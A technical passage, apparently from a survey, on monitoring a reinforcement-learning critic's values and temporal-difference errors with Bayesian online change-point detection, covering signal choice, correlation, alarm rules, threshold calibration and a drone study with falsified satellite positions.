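The simplest remedy is to monitor ΔV, the next value minus the current one. This requires only the critic and one stored number. As the agent approaches the goal, ΔV rises from 0.004 at 100 steps away to 0.009 at 10 steps away, so almost all of the trend disappears.

However, differencing turns a lasting shift in level into a single spike. If a false position suddenly moves the drone from 50 to 80 steps from the goal, ΔV is −0.16 for one step and then returns almost to normal. BOCPD treats this as an isolated outlier, and the run that began before the spike soon becomes the most probable again. A lasting change in ΔV requires a lasting change in the rate of progress. For example, if a heavier load halves the drone's speed, ΔV falls from 0.006 to 0.003 at 50 steps out. If the critic's output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, differencing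 raises the standard deviation to 0.028, so the 0.003 drop is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Differencing also gives neighbouring noise terms a correlation of −0.5.

Hussein and colleagues monitored this signal for both V and Q, testing whether the distribution of ΔV or ΔQ had changed significantly over time. In their three benchmark environments, the method detected changes of different sizes and speeds in the dynamics. They also used the changes in value to identify the context, meaning which version of the dynamics was in force, with an accuracy of up to 88 per cent. This best-case figure measures classification accuracy, not detection delay or false alarms. Its significance also depends on the number of contexts, since guessing between two equally common ones is right half the time. The study does not use BOCPD, but its results suggest that differences in value carry information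 about the dynamics.

### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error δ is closely related to ΔV. Rearranging its definition gives

$$\Delta V_t = \delta_t - r_t + (1-\gamma)\,V(s_{t+1})$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the temporal-difference error equals the change in value from one step to the next, plus the reward, minus one per cent of the next value. These two extra terms remove the trend that remains after differencing. If the critic is exact for the current policy and dynamics, the expected error at each step is zero whatever happened before, so the errors are uncorrelated. Their variance can still differ between stages, for example because a gust matters more near an obstacle.

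The errors of real critics tend to persist from one state to the next. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) models this by treating the modelling error at each step as a fraction ρ of the previous error plus an unpredictable remainder. A designer should therefore measure the correlation of the errors on nominal flights instead of assuming it is zero.

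Unlike any signal that uses only a frozen critic's outputs, the temporal-difference error can reveal a change in the reward. If the operator halves the bonus for arrival, the values stay the same but the error on arrival is −0.5. But the monitor needs a trustworthy reward at every step to compute this error. This is easy in the simple scheme, where the reward is 0 until the drone arrives, but harder if the reward depends on a measured position.

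Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, built a monitor on temporal-difference errors for a policy that routes messages through a network of mobile radios. They changed the reward so that each radio could calculate it from the acknowledgements it received. They then recorded errors during normal operation and estimated how far an error typically lies from its nearest neighbours. The monitor measures this distance for each new error, converts it into a tail probability p, and adds log(α/p) to a running score, where α is the chosen cutoff for an outlier. The score cannot fall below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. This method is a relative of CUSUM, not a form of BOCPD. The normal errors don't need to average zero, because the method compares new errors with recorded ones. After training with 12 radios, they tested the monitor on jamming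 and on a network of 50 radios, and the scores rose persistently in both cases.

### Detecting attacks with a Q-function

*Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023) also uses the temporal-difference error, to detect an attacker who controls the link between an agent and its system. The attacker sends the agent invented states that follow a learned model of the system, while steering the real system elsewhere. For each state-action pair, the detector averages these errors over all visits to remove noise in the rewards and transitions.

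Let ε be the largest error in the agent's learned Q-function. Without an attack, every average eventually lies within (1 + γ)ε of zero. During an attack, the invented next states have the wrong average value, so at least one average should move away from zero. How far it moves depends on the product of the spread of values across states and the smallest error in the attacker's model, measured over all the directions in which values can vary. If that product exceeds 2(1 + γ)ε, or about 4ε when γ = 0.99, the method is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, given enough visits. If all states have the same value, the product is zero and the method cannot detect an attack.

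The printed guarantee is too strong when the agent has more than one action. For example, an agent may have two actions, a perfect Q-function, and two states with values 1 above and 1 below their mean. If an attacker overestimates the probability of the worse state by 0.1 after every action, the theorem's lower bound on the average error is 0.28γ, but the actual average error is 0.20γ, so the attack stays below the threshold. Dividing the bound by the square root of the number of actions fixes this. The printed algorithm also compares the largest signed average with the threshold, although the theorem concerns absolute values, so it can miss errors that are all negative.

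Rani and Franceschetti prove theorems but report no experiments, and they do not use BOCPD. Their guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, with many visits to each state-action pair. A drone with continuous positions almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a designer would have to group states, and a single flight would leave most groups with few or no visits.

### Deviation from a nominal profile

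Another way to remove the trend is to compare each value with nominal values from the same stage of the task. If μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of nominal values at stage k, the monitored signal is

$$z_k = \frac{V(s_k) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Unlike differencing, subtracting the expected value from the observed value preserves lasting shifts and lets small losses of progress accumulate. A drone that starts 100 steps from the goal should have a value of 0.61 after 50 steps. At half speed, it has covered only 25 steps' worth of distance, so its value is 0.47. The deviation of −0.13 is far easier to detect than the change of 0.003 in the one-step difference, ΔV.

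The stage of the flight needs to be defined by something the fault can't alter. Distance to the goal doesn't meet this requirement, because a false position changes both the measured distance and the critic's input. The monitor then compares the wrong value with the profile for the same wrong distance and finds almost no deviation. Elapsed time avoids this problem but works poorly if flights start at different distances. For instance, starting 120 steps from the goal instead of 80 lowers the initial value from 0.45 to 0.30. In the simple reward scheme, the designer can use each flight's first value V₀ as the reference, because the value after k steps of an uneventful flight should be V₀/γᵏ. This assumes that V₀ is sound, so it can miss a fault that was already present at take-off.

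The last candidate signal is disagreement among several critics, which can rise even when their average value estimate stays normal. However, using several critics multiplies the computation, and they may all make the same mistake, which their disagreement would not reveal.

| Signal | Needed at run time | Shifts it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw V or Q | Critic and its inputs | Jumps to states with very different values | Normal progress looks like a series of changes |
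| Change in value | Critic and previous value | Sudden jumps and large changes in progress | A lasting shift in level leaves only one spike |
| Temporal-difference error | Critic and reward | Changes in dynamics or reward | The reward may be missing or wrong |
| Value minus nominal average | Critic, nominal profile and stage | Lasting shifts and gradual loss of progress | Needs comparable flights, and deviations stay correlated |
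| Critic disagreement | Several critics | Unfamiliar inputs | Critics can agree and still be wrong |

For a drone that flies similar missions, the deviation from a nominal profile is probably the best first choice. The temporal-difference error is a good second signal if a reliable reward is available. No study has compared all five signals under BOCPD, so this recommendation is based on the arithmetic above.

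### Correlation that remains

Subtracting a profile removes the trend, but a flight that is slightly behind schedule stays behind for many steps, so its deviations are correlated. The crudest remedy is thinning, which keeps only every k-th value. If the deviations follow an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.95, the correlation is 0.36 between values 20 steps apart and 0.10 between values 45 steps apart. With k = 45, a 500-step flight yields only 11 values, and a fault can begin up to 44 steps before the next kept value. Averaging each block of k values discards less information but has the same delay.

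Thinning may also need longer gaps between samples than a flight allows. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* measured a trained agent's rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Rewards were correlated across hundreds of steps, and the correlation between two steps depended on when they occurred in the episode as well as on the gap between them. A single correlation coefficient therefore describes these rewards poorly, and it may describe a critic's value estimates just as poorly.

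A less wasteful approach is to put the correlation into the predictive distribution. Tsaknaki, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2024), in *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters*, extend BOCPD to autoregressive data while keeping the calculation exact. For the AR(1) case with σ² as the known variance of values within a segment, the predictive distribution for a run of r ≥ 1 values is

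$$x_t \sim N\!\left(m_r + \rho\,(x_{t-1} - m_r),\;\; \sigma^2(1-\rho^2) + v_r(1-\rho)^2\right)$$

The prediction starts from the previous value and moves part of the way back towards the run's mean. The precision of that mean grows more slowly than with independent values:

$$\frac{1}{v_r} = \frac{1}{v_0} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[1 + (r-1)\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\right]$$

With ρ = 0.9, each value after the first counts as 1/19 of an independent observation, so a run of 20 values contains as much information about the mean as two independent ones. The run-length recursion stays the same. A new run still uses the prior N(m₀, v₀ + σ²) for its first value, because the model assumes segments are independent.

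This model allows for slow wandering and makes sudden jumps stand out. If a run of 20 values averages zero and the last value is also zero, the standard deviation of the next prediction is about 0.44σ. A jump of 4σ is then about nine standard deviations from the prediction, compared with about four if the model assumes independence. The basic version assumes the same variance and correlation in every segment. Tsaknaki and colleagues also developed versions in which one of these varies over time, but these have more parameters to estimate.

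An alternative is to remove the correlation first by monitoring x_t − ρx_{t−1}, a step called whitening. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, show that after a shift in the mean, the first whitened value contains the whole shift, but later ones contain only a fraction 1 − ρ of it. With ρ = 0.9, a shift of one standard deviation becomes 2.3 standard deviations of the whitened noise at the first step and 0.23 afterwards. A detector that assumes a constant shift therefore models the change incorrectly. Their detector, which is not Bayesian, models both the large first shift and the smaller one that follows.

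Fan and colleagues tried three detectors on telecommunications data, setting each threshold for a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over a million steps. On the first of three datasets, the detector that assumed independence reported 889 changes, and their autoregressive detector reported 4,030. For the changes that both found, the average delay was 29.3 steps with the first detector and 1.9 with the autoregressive one. The data had no labels, so the larger count may include false changes, but the difference in delay shows how much raising a threshold to make up for ignored correlation slows detection.

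The autoregressive approach needs enough nominal data. In simulations with strong correlation and a short training record, Fan and colleagues found that their detector did worse than the one that ignored correlation, because its coefficient estimates were unreliable. With 4,000 training values, including too many past values in the model reduced performance only slightly, less than including too few did. For a drone with 100-step flights, 4,000 values amount to 40 flights.

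The remaining option is one value per episode, such as the mean deviation over a flight. Separate flights are close to independent if the policy and conditions stay the same, so standard BOCPD fits well. Aljaafari and colleagues had good results with episode summaries of observations, but such a monitor cannot protect the flight in progress. Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only some stages of an episode. In a pendulum task, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* raised the penalty for control effort to up to three times its normal level, and a test on the plain mean reward missed the change. Tests that weighted each stage by its variance and correlations detected it every time. Episode means are therefore better suited to finding slow wear across a fleet than to triggering a backup controller.

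### Mean and variance from nominal data

The designer first records flights under normal conditions, using the same policy and critic that the drone will use, and then averages the values at each stage to get the profile. With N independent flights, the standard error of each mean is σ_k/√N, which is 18 per cent of a standard deviation for 30 flights and 6 per cent for 300. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to 30 trajectories, while *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* used up to 10,000 and found that 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. Recording more steps per flight does not make up for having too few flights, because errors at neighbouring stages come from the same flights and tend to have the same sign.

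The monitor needs separate estimates of the variance between flights, which reflects shifts in a whole flight's values, and the variance within a flight around its own level. Pooling all the data mixes the two. Suppose the total standard deviation at each stage is 0.10 and the between-flight standard deviation is 0.09. The within-flight standard deviation is then √(0.10² − 0.09²), or 0.044. A drop of 0.15 during a flight is 3.4 within-flight standard deviations but only 1.5 pooled ones. The noise variance σ² should therefore be the within-flight variance. The between-flight variance should be used in the prior for the first segment's mean, while later segments keep a wide prior that allows for faults.

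Differences in flight length distort the later part of a profile. If most drones arrive within 120 steps, the average at step 150 comes from a few slow flights, so a drone that is badly behind schedule will look normal. One solution is to stop using the profile when too few nominal flights remain and to treat a late arrival itself as a warning.

The designer should estimate the profile on some flights and check it on others, because deviations from a profile are too small on the flights used to estimate it. On the held-out flights, the deviations should have a mean near zero and a stable variance at every stage, and their correlations should match the chosen model. Any resampling should use whole flights, because shuffling individual steps destroys the correlations being checked.

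### Episode boundaries and critics that are still learning

The value is close to 1 at the end of a successful flight and may be 0.37 at the start of the next. A monitor that joins the values from separate flights will therefore find a change point at every take-off. In the temporal-difference error, the next value must be zero on arrival because no future reward follows. If the program uses the first value of the next flight instead, it adds a false error of 0.99 × 0.37. If a flight ends because of a time limit or a lost connection, the program has no valid next state and should omit the error.

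The safest approach for alarms during a flight is to restart the run-length calculation at each take-off and initialize the first run with the nominal statistics. A vague prior would let the monitor treat a fault present from the first step as normal. Restarting discards evidence of slow wear, so a second monitor can track each flight's mean deviation across the whole series.

While a critic is learning, the baseline for its value estimates changes with every update. A learned model of the environment has the same problem, which *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) avoids by training the model until it converges before monitoring begins. The model's prediction errors then stay roughly flat, and any error more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean counts as a change.

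An agent that has to keep learning can use a frozen copy of the critic for monitoring while another copy continues to train. The policy may still change, so after each policy update the designer should record new nominal flights and re-estimate the profile. The designer should also replace the frozen critic once its values no longer match the new policy's returns. Until the new profile is ready, the monitor has no reliable baseline, so the drone needs another safeguard.

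## Setting the hazard rate and the alarm rule

At each step, BOCPD produces a probability for every run length, but an operator needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a change has occurred. Yoshizawa (2022), in *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts*, notes that Adams and MacKay gave no rule for converting the probabilities into that answer. The designer has to choose a score (the most obvious one does not work), a threshold and a hazard rate.

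### Why the probability of run length 0 cannot serve as a score

The most obvious score is the posterior probability of run length 0. With a constant hazard H = 1/λ, it always equals H, as mentioned earlier, and the proof is short. Let W be the total weight of all runs after the program has scored the new value, which is the sum of P(r_{t−1} = r, x_{1:t−1}) π_t(r) over r. The change step and the growth steps then give

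$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = H\,W, \qquad \sum_{r \ge 1} P(r_t = r,\, x_{1:t}) = (1-H)\,W$$

$$P(r_t = 0 \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{H\,W}{H\,W + (1-H)\,W} = H$$

The data enter only through W, which cancels, so the alarm never sounds if the threshold is above H and sounds at every step if it is below H.

*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023), a review of detection methods, makes this mistake. It presents this quantity as the probability of a change at time t and says the run length drops to zero as the probability nears one. The probability cannot rise like this with a constant hazard. If the hazard varies with run length, the probability can move, but only between the smallest and largest hazard. For a part that wears out, the hazard is lowest on short runs, so the probability would fall after a change.

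Fearnhead and Liu's ordering is an exception because its first entry is the run that begins with the new value. In the worked example, where two values of 4 follow 20 values averaging 0, that run has a probability of 0.75 at the first 4.

### Scores that respond to the data

Yoshizawa compares the most probable run length with that of the previous step and reports a change whenever it has not grown. In the worked example, it falls from 20 to 1 at the first 4, so the alarm is immediate. An isolated outlier of 4 also triggers an immediate alarm, because the most probable run length doesn't return to 22 until the next step. With those settings, ordinary noise causes such a fall about once in 2,900 steps, which alone gives a false alarm on about one in six 500-step flights.

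Another score is the total probability on short runs,

$$S_t = \sum_{r=0}^{\tau} P(r_t = r \mid x_{1:t}),$$

with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, use a sum of this kind over neighbouring run lengths. They point out that after a change several starting times can be plausible, which splits the probability between them. Five neighbouring runs with a probability of 0.19 each would all miss a threshold of 0.9, although their sum is 0.95.

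With τ = 5, the first value of 4 in the worked example raises S to 0.75 and the second raises it above 0.999, so the alarm comes one step later than under Yoshizawa's rule. If the first 4 is an isolated outlier, S drops back to 0.09 and there is no alarm.

This protection is limited because a single value 4.3 or more noise standard deviations from the old mean pushes S above 0.9. After an outlier of 6 standard deviations followed by one value of 0, the old run has a probability of 0.02, and a run that began just after the outlier has a probability of 0.88. S then stays high until the new run is longer than τ, much as it would after a lasting jump. The designer can distinguish the two cases by checking the new run's estimated mean, which is close to the old level after an outlier and far from it after a jump.

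Wendelberger and colleagues measured the effect of outliers in nine simulated scenarios. Each series had 270 time points, one outlier and one real change. Plain BOCPD averaged between 0.91 and 1.03 false detections per series, or about one per outlier. In their remedy, when the monitor detects a possible change, the program recalculates the run lengths with each recent value left out in turn and deletes any value whose probability of being an outlier exceeds 0.9. This reduced false detections to between 0.02 and 0.32 per series with almost no effect on detection delay.

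They also tested the method from *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018), which reduces the influence of extreme values on the Bayesian update. In the four scenarios where they ran it, it averaged 0.20 to 0.50 false detections per series, but its detection delay was 20 to 34 values instead of three or four.

S falls again after a lasting change because the new run eventually becomes longer than τ, so the program has to record the alarm when it occurs. If a backup controller takes over at the first alarm, a simpler score is the total probability of all runs that began after take-off, which equals one minus the probability of the first run. This score needs no window and stays high after a lasting change.

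It is also close to a long-established test. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Shiryaev studied a stream with a single change at a geometrically distributed time. He showed that the best test raises an alarm when the posterior probability that the change has happened crosses a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of an alarm before the change at or below α, because whenever an alarm is raised, the posterior probability that the change has not yet happened is at most α. This guarantee depends on the assumed frequency of changes and on the model of the data. If real faults are rarer than λ implies, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

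The last candidate is the predictive density of the new value, averaged over all runs, which the program already calculates as the denominator of the posterior. An unusually low density raises an alarm. In the worked example, the density is 0.39 for a value of 0 and 0.00076 for the first 4. It recovers to 0.21 at the second 4 because the new run now predicts values near 4. The score therefore gives the same brief signal for an outlier and a lasting jump. A lasting shift of one standard deviation lowers the density only to about 0.24, well within normal variation, and the score does not accumulate evidence over time. The density also depends on the units of the signal, so a threshold chosen for one critic cannot be reused for another with a different reward scale.

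| Alarm rule | Isolated value of 4 | Lasting jump to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable run length fails to grow | False alarm (20, then 1, then 22) | Alarm at first value (20, then 1, then 2) |
| Probability of run lengths 0 to 5 above 0.9 | No alarm (0.75, then 0.09) | Alarm at second value (0.75, then above 0.999) |
| Predictive density below 0.001 | False alarm (0.00076, then 0.10) | Alarm at first value (0.00076, then 0.21) |

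For a critic, the best default alarm rule is probably a threshold on the total probability of runs that began after take-off. This probability combines evidence over many steps, which is necessary for detecting small shifts, and the threshold can be tuned.

### The start of a mission

If monitoring starts at r₀ = 0, the simpler rule of raising an alarm whenever the most probable run length is at most τ gives false alarms for the first τ steps of every flight. No run length can exceed t after t values, so the condition holds during those steps whatever the data. With τ = 10 and ten steps per second, the false alarms last one second. A threshold on the total probability of short runs has the same problem, because that probability equals 1 throughout those steps.

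Adams and MacKay's alternative start, which spreads the initial probability over many run lengths, solves only half of this problem. With λ = 250, run lengths from 0 to 10 start with a total probability of about 4 per cent, so S is low. But 0 is still the most probable single run length, and the most probable run length cannot exceed t after t values.

The usual remedy is a warm-up of at least τ steps, during which the program ignores alarms. A fault during the warm-up goes unreported, and if τ is small, the short-run score may have fallen again by the time the warm-up ends. The program also needs a warm-up after every restart. Otherwise, an alarm that resets the run length to 0 triggers another at the next step, and so on indefinitely.

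Starting the monitor with a run of nominal data, as suggested earlier to fix vague early predictions, also solves this problem if the run's starting length is above τ. The alarm condition is then false at take-off, and the monitor can detect a fault from the first step. Adding up the probabilities of only the runs that began after take-off has the same effect, because the first run then never counts towards the score.

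### Choosing λ

Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 for both the well-log data and daily stock returns. On a 500-step flight, that value implies two expected changes and a 13 per cent chance of none. With λ = 10,000, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance of none is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An operator who expects a fault on one flight in a thousand would need λ to be about 500,000.

The operator rarely knows the true frequency of faults, but a rough guess is enough. Raising λ from 250 to 10,000 divides the hazard by 40 and the odds of a newly started run by about as much. Raising the alarm threshold has much the same effect, so the designer can set λ from a plausible fault frequency and use the threshold to control false alarms. Yoshizawa's rule has no threshold, so λ is its main sensitivity control, and smaller values make it more sensitive.

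A small λ is a particular problem when the score covers all runs since take-off. With λ = 250, the prior probability of at least one change by the end of a 500-step flight is 87 per cent, so the score stays low only if the data provide steady evidence against a change. With λ = 10,000, the prior probability is 5 per cent.

### A rough formula for the delay

Suppose the signal's mean jumps by δ noise standard deviations (δ here is a jump size, not a temporal-difference error). Measure the values in units of the noise, with the old mean at 0 and the new one at δ. The log of the likelihood ratio between the new and old means for one value x is

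$$\log \frac{N(x;\,\delta,\,1)}{N(x;\,0,\,1)} = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

After the jump, x averages δ, so each value adds δ²/2 on average. The run that begins at the jump starts with odds of about H against the old run. It overtakes the old run when the accumulated evidence reaches log(1/H), which takes roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(1/H)}{\delta^2/2}$$

steps. For H = 0.01, this is about 9 steps when δ = 1 and 37 when δ = 0.5.

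| λ = 1/H | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 steps | 9 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 250 | 44 steps | 11 steps | 2.8 steps |
| 10,000 | 74 steps | 18 steps | 4.6 steps |

Halving the jump quadruples the detection delay, whereas multiplying the expected run length λ by 100 only doubles it. If the alarm fires only when the new run is at least nine times as probable as the old one, it needs another log 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence.

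The formula assumes that the values are independent and that the old mean, the new mean and the noise variance are known. In practice, the detector has to estimate the new mean from the data, so its early predictions for the new run are less accurate. With a prior variance of 9 and H = 0.01, the delay rises from 9 to about 13 steps for δ = 1, and from 37 to about 58 steps for δ = 0.5.

The old run also absorbs the new values, which matters if the run is short. If it contains N values when the jump occurs, the average evidence for a change cannot exceed about Nδ²/2, however long the monitor runs. With N = 20 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 2.5, below the 4.6 that H = 0.01 requires. A monitor that starts without nominal data will therefore usually miss a shift of this size if it occurs 20 steps into the flight.

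Correlation has an even larger effect on the detection delay. If the noise follows an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 and the predictive distribution allows for it, the first value after a jump of one standard deviation adds 2.6 nats of evidence, and each later value adds only 0.026. The delay at H = 0.01 is then about 76 steps, compared with 9 for independent noise.

Detection delay depends on jump size whichever detector is used. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* gives a lower bound on the average delay for streams with a finite set of outcomes. For a small false-alarm probability α, the bound is proportional to log(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distributions before and after the change differ. For two normal distributions δ standard deviations apart, this divergence is δ²/2. *A Note on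 Online Change Point Detection* (2020) finds the same inverse-square dependence on δ for a CUSUM detector and proves that its delay is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

### Restarted BOCPD

Standard BOCPD has no comparable guarantee, because the weight of a new run depends on the total weight of all existing runs. That total contains a term for every possible combination of earlier change points, so it is hard to bound. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Féraud, 2020) changes the algorithm to avoid this total.

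This version is for Bernoulli streams, in which each value is 0 or 1. For every possible starting time since the last restart, the program keeps a forecaster that predicts the next value from the data since that time. After n values of which k were 1, a forecaster predicts that the next value will be 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). A new forecaster's initial weight is a small number η times the probability that the oldest forecaster gave to all the data so far. The other forecasters do not affect this weight.

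The program restarts and discards all earlier data when any newer forecaster has a larger weight than the oldest one. If the oldest forecaster has a factor of 1 in place of η, this happens when a newer forecaster's log-likelihood since its starting time exceeds the oldest one's over the same period by more than log(1/η). The restart also serves as the alarm, and η replaces the hazard rate.

Alami and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm before the change is at most α. If η is also large enough relative to the size of the change, the program detects the change within a stated delay, with probability at least 1 − α. When the time before the change is very long, this delay approaches log(1/α)/(2Δ²), where Δ is the change in the probability of a 1. For example, if that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and α = 0.01, the limiting delay is about 26 steps,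 while the lower bound on the delay based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 15 steps.

The recommended setting for η is about 1/n, where n is the number of values since the last restart. This has the right order of magnitude for large n, but it does not satisfy the printed false-alarm condition for a typical flight. With n = 500 and α = 0.05, the condition requires η to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ even for the most favourable starting time, whereas 1/500 is 0.002. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so 1/n may still work well, but the theorem does not guarantee its false-alarm rate. An η small enough to meet the condition would roughly triple the evidence needed for an alarm.

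*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* extends the method and its guarantees to multinomial streams, in which each value is one of a fixed set of categories. It also states, without proof, that the guarantees extend to the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. Even a proof for independent normal values would not cover a critic's value estimates, which are correlated and have a trend. Sorting the estimates into ten bins would produce categories, but consecutive estimates would still be correlated. The method would also ignore the order of the bins, so a move to the next bin would count as much as a move across the whole range.

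The restarted version also needs some adaptation before it can trigger a backup controller. *A Pragmatical Approach to Anomaly Detection Evaluation in Edge Cloud Systems* (2024) tested it on 500 simulated streams with normal noise and a change at step 200. The output did not provide the fixed detections that automated decisions need, so the study added a stopping rule. That rule uses detections averaged over many runs, and a drone in flight provides only one.

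In *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, Cheng and Maghsudi (2023) reduce false alarms by having neighbouring agents vote. Each agent runs the restarted detector on the rewards of its available actions, and a majority vote among neighbours decides whether to restart. In a drone fleet, voting could filter out isolated false alarms when the whole fleet faces the same change, but it would also suppress a correct alarm about a damaged rotor on one drone.

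Yoshizawa restarts BOCPD after each detected change because the standard version can attribute the signal's distance from the prior mean to noise when the noise variance is unknown and the signal moves far away. In one of his test streams, the mean climbs in steps of 10 up to 80, while the noise standard deviation stays at 1. With a prior mean of 0 and his settings of κ = a = b = 1, ten values near 80 give an expected noise variance of about 580, or a standard deviation of 24, so the next jump of 10 looks like ordinary noise. At each restart, his program resets the parameters and measures later values relative to the first value of the new segment. For a critic with a known range of returns, a sufficiently wide prior is a simpler way to limit the problem.

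### Calibrating the threshold on nominal missions

Since no theorem covers a critic's value estimates, the designer has to set the threshold from data. One target is the average run length, the expected number of steps before a false alarm. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package for online detection, calibrates a CUSUM threshold for this target on 20,000 simulated streams without a change and checks the result on 100,000 others. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential in that setting, so the designer can convert an average run length into a probability per mission. Flights with distinct stages may not fit this pattern, because false alarms can cluster at take-off or near an obstacle.

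It is therefore more direct to control the probability of at least one false alarm per mission. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) does this for a monitoring window of fixed length. It simulates many windows without a change, records the most extreme score in each, and uses the distribution of these extremes to set the cutoff. Because each window keeps its scores in order, the method allows for the dependence between them. For a critic, recorded nominal flights can take the place of the simulated windows:

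1. Divide the nominal missions into three groups. Use one to estimate the profile, the noise variance and any correlation, another to set the threshold, and the last to check it.
2. Fix λ, the priors, the alarm score and any warm-up before looking at the second group.
3. Run the complete monitor on each mission in the second group and record its highest score. Use log-odds instead of probabilities, because high scores otherwise crowd together just below 1.
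4. For a false-alarm probability of α per mission and N missions, let k be α(N + 1) rounded down. Set the threshold to the k-th highest of the N recorded maxima, and raise an alarm only above it.
5. Run the monitor with this threshold on the third group and count the missions with a false alarm.

The fourth step works because, if future nominal missions resemble the recorded ones, a new mission's maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 maxima. It therefore exceeds the k-th highest recorded maximum with probability k/(N + 1), on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 missions, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum gives a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, and setting it at the highest gives 1 per cent. With 30 missions, even the highest gives 3.2 per cent, so a 1 per cent target requires more flights or a simulator. The check needs still more data,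 because even 300 missions with no false alarms give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on the false-alarm probability.

The threshold also depends on how accurately the first group determines the baseline. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) allows for this by simulating new baseline data for each of its 1,000 calibration sequences. It sets a threshold on a posterior probability to give about one false-alarm episode per 200 steps, and achieves 0.992. False alarms at that rate are far too frequent for a drone, but the designer can similarly repeat the calibration with different random divisions of the missions. If the threshold varies widely between divisions, there are too few nominal flights.

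Yoshizawa's rule has no threshold, so its fourth step is different. The designer can run the monitor with a range of λ values and choose the smallest one that keeps false alarms within the limit.

A low false-alarm rate is of little use if the monitor detects changes too slowly. After setting the threshold, the designer should add jumps of known size to held-out flights, including the smallest jump that would endanger the mission, and measure the detection delay. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) selects the lowest threshold that meets its false-alarm target and marks a configuration as failed if none does. A monitor that meets the target but detects the smallest dangerous jump too late should also count as failed. Lowering its threshold would bring the false alarms back, so the designer needs a less noisy signal or a better model of the signal's correlation.

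## A drone study that monitored critic values under falsified positions

In July 2025, Panda and Guo of Cranfield University posted a preprint in which BOCPD monitors the Q-values of a simulated drone while an attacker falsifies its satellite position. The preprint is the most direct evidence on whether BOCPD works on a critic's value estimates. They report near-perfect accuracy but do not give the hazard rate, the alarm threshold or the detection delay. The alarm rule they print probably needs additions to reach that accuracy.

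### The drone and its training

The drone has to reach a goal while avoiding one moving obstacle. It calculates its position from satellite signals, and the obstacle broadcasts its own position and velocity by radio. The state consists of the obstacle's velocity, the vector from the drone to the goal, and the vector from the drone to the obstacle, shortened by the obstacle's radius. Both vectors depend on the drone's position, so a false position makes the obstacle and the goal appear to be somewhere else.

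The policy steers the drone indirectly, through a flow-field model that pulls the drone towards the goal and bends its path around the obstacle. The policy's three actions set how strongly the obstacle repels the drone, how strongly the field pushes it sideways, and the angle of the sideways push. At each step, the simulator multiplies the resulting velocity by the step's duration and adds the result to the drone's position. It does not model the drone's mass or motors.

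The reward has three parts:

- At every step, the drone loses the remaining distance to the goal as a fraction of the initial distance. It gains 3 on arrival.
- Inside the obstacle's radius, it loses between 1 and 2, depending on how close it is to the centre.
- Within 0.4 metres of that radius, it loses at least 0.3.

Most rewards are therefore negative, and the value rises as the drone approaches the goal.

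Panda and Guo trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. The critic learns Q(s,a) from recorded steps, and the actor learns to choose the action that the critic values most. Training lasted 200 episodes of up to 500 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent acted at random for the first 30 episodes, after which its reward rose and then levelled off. Panda and Guo show one training curve and do not compare the critic's estimates with the returns that followed, so the detection results apply to a single critic of unknown accuracy.

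A different critic might respond differently to the same false position. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), a companion study with a similar simulator, estimated how fast a critic's output changes between neighbouring state-action pairs. The estimate was 0.5 for an ordinary DDPG agent and 6.0 for an agent trained against an opponent that disturbed its actions. A monitor tuned to one critic would need new settings for the other.

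### The false position and the fall in value

The disturbance begins after t = 100 s. Over 50 time steps, the position estimate moves from the drone's true position to (0, 0, 0), covering another 2 per cent of the way at each step, and then stays there. The study does not give the length of a time step, so the duration of the move in seconds is unknown.

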